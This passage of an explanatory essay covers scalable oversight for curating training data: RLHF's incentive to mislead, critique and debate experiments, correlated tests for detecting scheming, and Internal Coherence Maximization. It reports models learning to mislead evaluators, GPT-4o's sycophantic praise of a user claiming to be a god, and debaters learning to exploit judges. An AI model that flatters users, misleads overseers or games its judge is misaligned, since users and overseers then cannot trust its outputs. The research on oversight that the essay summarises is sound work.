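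Chandna and colleagues then reran the story task with the general reward, a newer model that reasoned before answering, and full stories for both models. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they took the stories away again, the model learned very little, but its reward no longer rose while its accuracy fell. They didn't repeat the human study, the training with the task-specific reward, or the full programming experiment. Wen's team replied that they had deliberately limited the reward model's information because real evaluators often lack time to check a long text.

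The rebuttal convincingly argues that, for ordinary RLHF, the original numbers are a poor guide to what happens when developers give the model and its judge the material they need. But on a hard-to-evaluate task the judge lacks something it needs, so the reply is partly convincing too. Neither team tested the most relevant case, in which the model can read the whole story and the judge can't. The model could then be able to give the right answer but earn more approval for a different one.

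Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in deployed systems trained on users' reactions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 that made the model extremely sycophantic. When a user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, it answered, "That's incredibly powerful." Anyone can recognise this reply as bad, which is why the failure came to light. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses which patterns in preference data make models more sycophantic, and *Machine Bullshit* (2025) argues that the same pressure can make models indifferent to truth more generally, leading to problems such as vague wording and unverified claims.

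### A long answer with one disputed step

If evaluators approve the wrong outputs, developers can try to improve the evaluation. Suppose a model writes a ten-page answer recommending that a hospital screen everyone over 60 for a certain cancer. Halfway through, it cites a study in which the share of patients alive five years after diagnosis rose from 40% to 70% with screening. The hospital manager judging the answer finds it thorough and approves it.

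The step is a mistake. Suppose a patient will die of the cancer at 70 whatever anyone does. Without screening, doctors find the tumour at 67 and the patient survives for three years after diagnosis. With screening, they find it at 63 and the patient survives for seven. Five-year survival has improved, but the patient hasn't lived any longer.

A second model could then write a critique for the manager. The critique covers only the half page with the survival figure. It explains that survival is counted from diagnosis, so earlier diagnosis raises the figure even if patients live no longer. The manager could not have found this flaw but can follow the explanation.

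In a debate, the first model may respond that earlier treatment probably saves lives too. Its opponent follows with a question about how many people per thousand invited died of the cancer in each arm of the trial. The manager looks up the two numbers, finds them nearly equal, and rejects the answer. The judgement depended on one step that a non-expert could check. In a chain of reasoning, one faulty step is enough to invalidate the conclusion, so a critic has to find only one.

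Developers can also decompose the answer into parts and have people or models check each one. This takes more work than using a critic, but it doesn't depend on the critic noticing the right flaw. Becker and colleagues' filter worked this way when it checked single claims against Wikipedia. In the screening example, a claim-by-claim check might well pass the survival figure, because the figure is accurate. The error is in what the answer infers from the figure, so that inference has to be one of the parts checked.

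All three methods are meant to meet the first two conditions. They help people recognise good outputs and can correct an error that every unaided evaluator makes. They fail if the critic shares the evaluators' misconception or if the manager trusts an invented objection.

### How much critiques and debates help

Experiments with critiques and debates have given mixed results. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that critiques by models have helped people find flaws in summaries and code, though the critics sometimes invent problems. They also cite a finding that bigger models write outputs that are harder to criticise but are better critics, so the two effects partly offset each other.

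In the researchers' own experiments, a weaker model judged whether a stronger model's solution to a programming or logic puzzle was correct. In consultancy, the comparison condition, the judge read only the stronger model's defence of its solution. In debate, the judge also read whether a critic agreed, and the critic's reasons. The researchers scored the judges on a 100-point measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions.

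Debate raised the score by about 14 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models, although one of these gains fell to 7 points with a simpler prompt. It made no measurable difference in the other two. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge also checked what the critic said. In the two pairings without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judges checked much less themselves once they had a critic's opinion to summarise.

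Where debate helped, judges accepted wrong solutions less often (the rate fell by 7 to 10 points) and rejected correct ones about as often as before. A single critique produced nearly all of the benefit, since removing the later rounds of argument had no measurable effect. Anyone assembling a dataset may therefore need only an answer, one critique and a verdict, at least for puzzles with checkable solutions. Elasky and colleagues suggest testing beforehand whether the critic beats the judge, but on a hard-to-evaluate task, that test requires the correct answers that the judge was supposed to provide.

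People also seem to benefit from debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people to judge claims about little-known developments in science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life. They designed the study so that about half the judges would start with a false belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite claims, in three short turns each.

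Judges chose the true claim 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% after it. With a single adviser arguing for one claim, accuracy did not meaningfully change, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group started lower and had more room to improve, so it is fairer to compare final scores, which were about nine points higher with debate. Judges who saw a debate still chose wrongly about 42% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%.

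The gain may also be limited to the claim being debated. When people read a debate about one claim and then judged a related one, their accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the difference was far from statistically significant. Debate did not reliably help AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% and seemed to lower Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 79.0%. These judges were already right about most claims without debate, so they had less room to improve than the people did.

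An earlier experiment, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), found a similar pattern for claims about COVID-19. Debate raised people's accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, and it helped those who doubted the scientific consensus about as much as those who accepted it. Among people who accepted the consensus, a single adviser lowered accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9%. Ordinary RLHF may carry the same risk, because its evaluators also typically read a persuasive answer with nobody arguing against it.

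These experiments mostly measure what a judge decides after one debate. If developers train models to win debates, the models may learn what sways the judge, just as they may in RLHF. Carro and colleagues cite two results from 2026. In one, training with debate produced less reward hacking than ordinary training on an AI judge's ratings. In the other, debaters became more accurate at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge. Carro and colleagues also cite a theoretical argument that a judge's systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win. More varied judges might reduce that risk, provided they don't all make the same error.

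### Judgement that remains after decomposition

The hospital manager's question could be reduced to two numbers. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that the hardest questions in safety research can be reduced so easily. For example, part of assessing whether a new AI system is scheming may be deciding how relevant an experiment on a deliberately misbehaving model is to the new system. This question is smaller than the original, but experts may still disagree about it and may all be wrong. Existing methods for scalable oversight, which aim to help people supervise systems that outperform them, assume that a person can judge each part correctly.

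According to Bowkis and colleagues, decomposition still helps as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole, though they consider it an open question how often that holds in alignment research. It probably holds quite often. An evaluator deciding whether one experiment is relevant at least knows which paper to read, and a critic can point out differences between the two systems.

Their other objection is harder to answer. Debate works well on a deductive argument because each step is either sound or not. It is less suited to combining uncertain pieces of evidence, like the ten papers they imagined, that may share a false assumption.

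Suppose a new system has a 50% chance of scheming, and it passes ten tests. A safe system passes each test 80% of the time. The tests all rest on one assumption about how such systems work, which has an 80% chance of being true. If the assumption is true, a scheming system passes each test 40% of the time. If it is false, the tests can't detect scheming, so a scheming system also passes each one 80% of the time. A scheming system's chance of passing any one test is therefore 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 48%.

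Someone who treats the tests as independent will calculate the odds in favour of safety as

$$\left(\frac{0.8}{0.48}\right)^{10} \approx 165$$

which leaves a probability of scheming of 0.6%. The correct calculation considers the two cases separately:

$$\frac{0.8^{10}}{0.8\times 0.4^{10} + 0.2\times 0.8^{10}} \approx 5$$

The probability of scheming is then about 17%, nearly thirty times as high, even though the evaluator read every single test correctly.

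A good critic could help a great deal by objecting that all ten tests share an assumption. But the evaluator would still have to estimate how likely the assumption is to be true, without a table of probabilities to consult. In real research, shared assumptions are also harder to list. Bowkis and colleagues point out that groups of papers can depend on one another even when no two of them seem connected.

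They suggest that AI researchers could borrow a technique from engineers, who map how pieces of evidence depend on each other when they argue that a system is safe. They also suggest that an AI agent could condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people could read properly. To score the result, a second agent would try to predict the conclusions of the original research from the new studies alone. Condensing the research would leave fewer pieces of evidence to combine, but an assumption shared by all the original papers would probably remain in the new studies.

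### Labels from the model's own consistency

Another approach avoids human labels. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) let a pretrained model label a set of examples and then fine-tuned it on those labels. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), looks for labels that fit together. For a set *D* of examples *x* with labels *y*, it tries to maximise

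$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_{i} \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus \{(x_i,y_i)\}\big) - I(D)$$

The sum measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others. *I*(*D*) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same arithmetic problem both labeled "true", and α balances the two terms.

Suppose the model has to label four statements as true or false. Two make opposite claims about whether lying or honesty is more harmless, and two make opposite claims about whether cheating on software tests or writing correct code is more harmless. The only logical constraint is that one statement in each pair is true and the other false, which leaves four possible labellings. Because the model has learned what "harmless" means, it finds the labels easiest to predict when honesty and correct code are both labelled more harmless.

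The search starts with about eight random labels. It picks an example, gives it the most probable label under the model, given the other labels, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises, and occasionally if the score falls, to avoid getting stuck. It can return to earlier examples and correct their labels.

The table compares the accuracy of Llama models after training on ICM's labels and on labels from outside.

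| Task | Outside labels | Accuracy with outside labels | Accuracy with ICM's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking grade-school mathematics | Correct | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| Recognising true answers on TruthfulQA | Correct | 92.0% | 90.9% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless answer | Human | 65.5% | 68.0% |
| Telling whether a man or a woman wrote a blog post | Correct | 80.5% | 79.7% |

The last task is the most relevant to work that humans can't reliably evaluate, because people got only about 60% right. The model was clearly better at it, and ICM brought out that ability without anyone demonstrating it.

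Wen and colleagues also tried ICM on a much larger scale. They used it to label 5,000 pairs of answers, trained a reward model on the labels, and used that reward model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored about as well as one trained with high-quality human labels, though it did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. Another of Anthropic's reward models scored both assistants. If that model learned some of its standards from people, it might not have penalized either assistant for a mistake that people commonly make.

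These results bear directly on Cotra's problem. ICM uses no human labels, so no rater's mistake gets into the dataset, and it could satisfy the second condition where human labels can't. On TruthfulQA, the model mostly settled on the truth, even though common misconceptions also form a coherent pattern.

Wen and colleagues also demonstrated one of the method's limits. They defined good poems as those that mention the sun, asked the model which of two poems was better, and found that ICM did no better than guessing. ICM can find only concepts that stand out in what the model has already learned, so a curator with an unusual standard still has to show the model what it is.

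On a hard-to-evaluate task, the wrong concept may stand out. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that earlier consistency-based methods often failed because many features of text are logically consistent. An 1880 physicist's beliefs about the aether fit together and predict one another. So do a careful doctor's answers, including wrong ones about a drug interaction that no doctor has noticed. A model that labels statements by what informed people accept would also score highly on TruthfulQA, because the right answers are well documented on the web. The task of identifying whether a man or a woman wrote a blog post is better evidence, because readers couldn't do it well. But the model's training text included a great deal of writing by both men and women, often with the writer's gender identifiable.

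*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) treats ICM, debate and some related methods as versions of one procedure, which searches for the behaviour that is jointly most probable according to the pretrained model. If that is right, these methods can remove inconsistencies, but a consistent error from pretraining may remain.

ICM doesn't meet the fourth condition either. Wen and colleagues expect people to keep writing the principles that a model should follow, and to check that the model interprets them as intended. They suggest using scalable oversight for the checking, which again relies on human judgement.

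### Better judgement as a source of datasets

Each of these methods can produce a curated dataset, so they do not compete with curated data. ICM already outputs a fixed set of labelled examples, about 2,500 in the experiments on mathematics and TruthfulQA. A debate ends in a verdict on an answer, and a curator can keep the answers that win their debates.

The benefit is easy to estimate with the earlier example in which 5% of a model's answers are excellent. A judge who approves 80% of the excellent answers and 20% of the rest ends up with a dataset that is 17% excellent. If a critic helps the judge reject more of the ordinary answers, so that only 10% of them pass, the share becomes

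$$\frac{0.8\times 0.05}{0.8\times 0.05 + 0.1\times 0.95} \approx 30\%$$

Cutting the judge's false approvals by ten percentage points, about the reduction Elasky and colleagues got with the best critics, nearly doubles the share of excellent answers in the dataset. If the judge approves only 1% of the ordinary answers, 81% of the dataset is excellent.

Using the assisted judge to curate a fixed dataset also has advantages over training the model directly against that judge. Curators can use a slow process for a thousand examples, with several critics, a long debate and a day of checking for each, which would be impractical for the hundreds of thousands of attempts in reinforcement learning. A fixed dataset also prevents training from continually steering the model towards errors that the judge misses. In the example with convincing errors, a model trained to imitate the approved answers was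 right 73% of the time, compared with 8% for a model strongly optimised for the same judges' approval.

Curators can also store each critique in the dataset, along with the evidence that settled it, so that people with better tools can return to the doubtful examples later. If the hospital manager had approved the screening answer, a later reviewer could see from this record that nobody had asked about deaths.

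The dataset's quality still depends on the judgement behind it. If neither the judge nor the critics know that five-year survival can be misleading, the judge will approve every screening answer that relies on it. The critiques will be thorough in other respects but miss this error, and the model will learn it from the approved answers.
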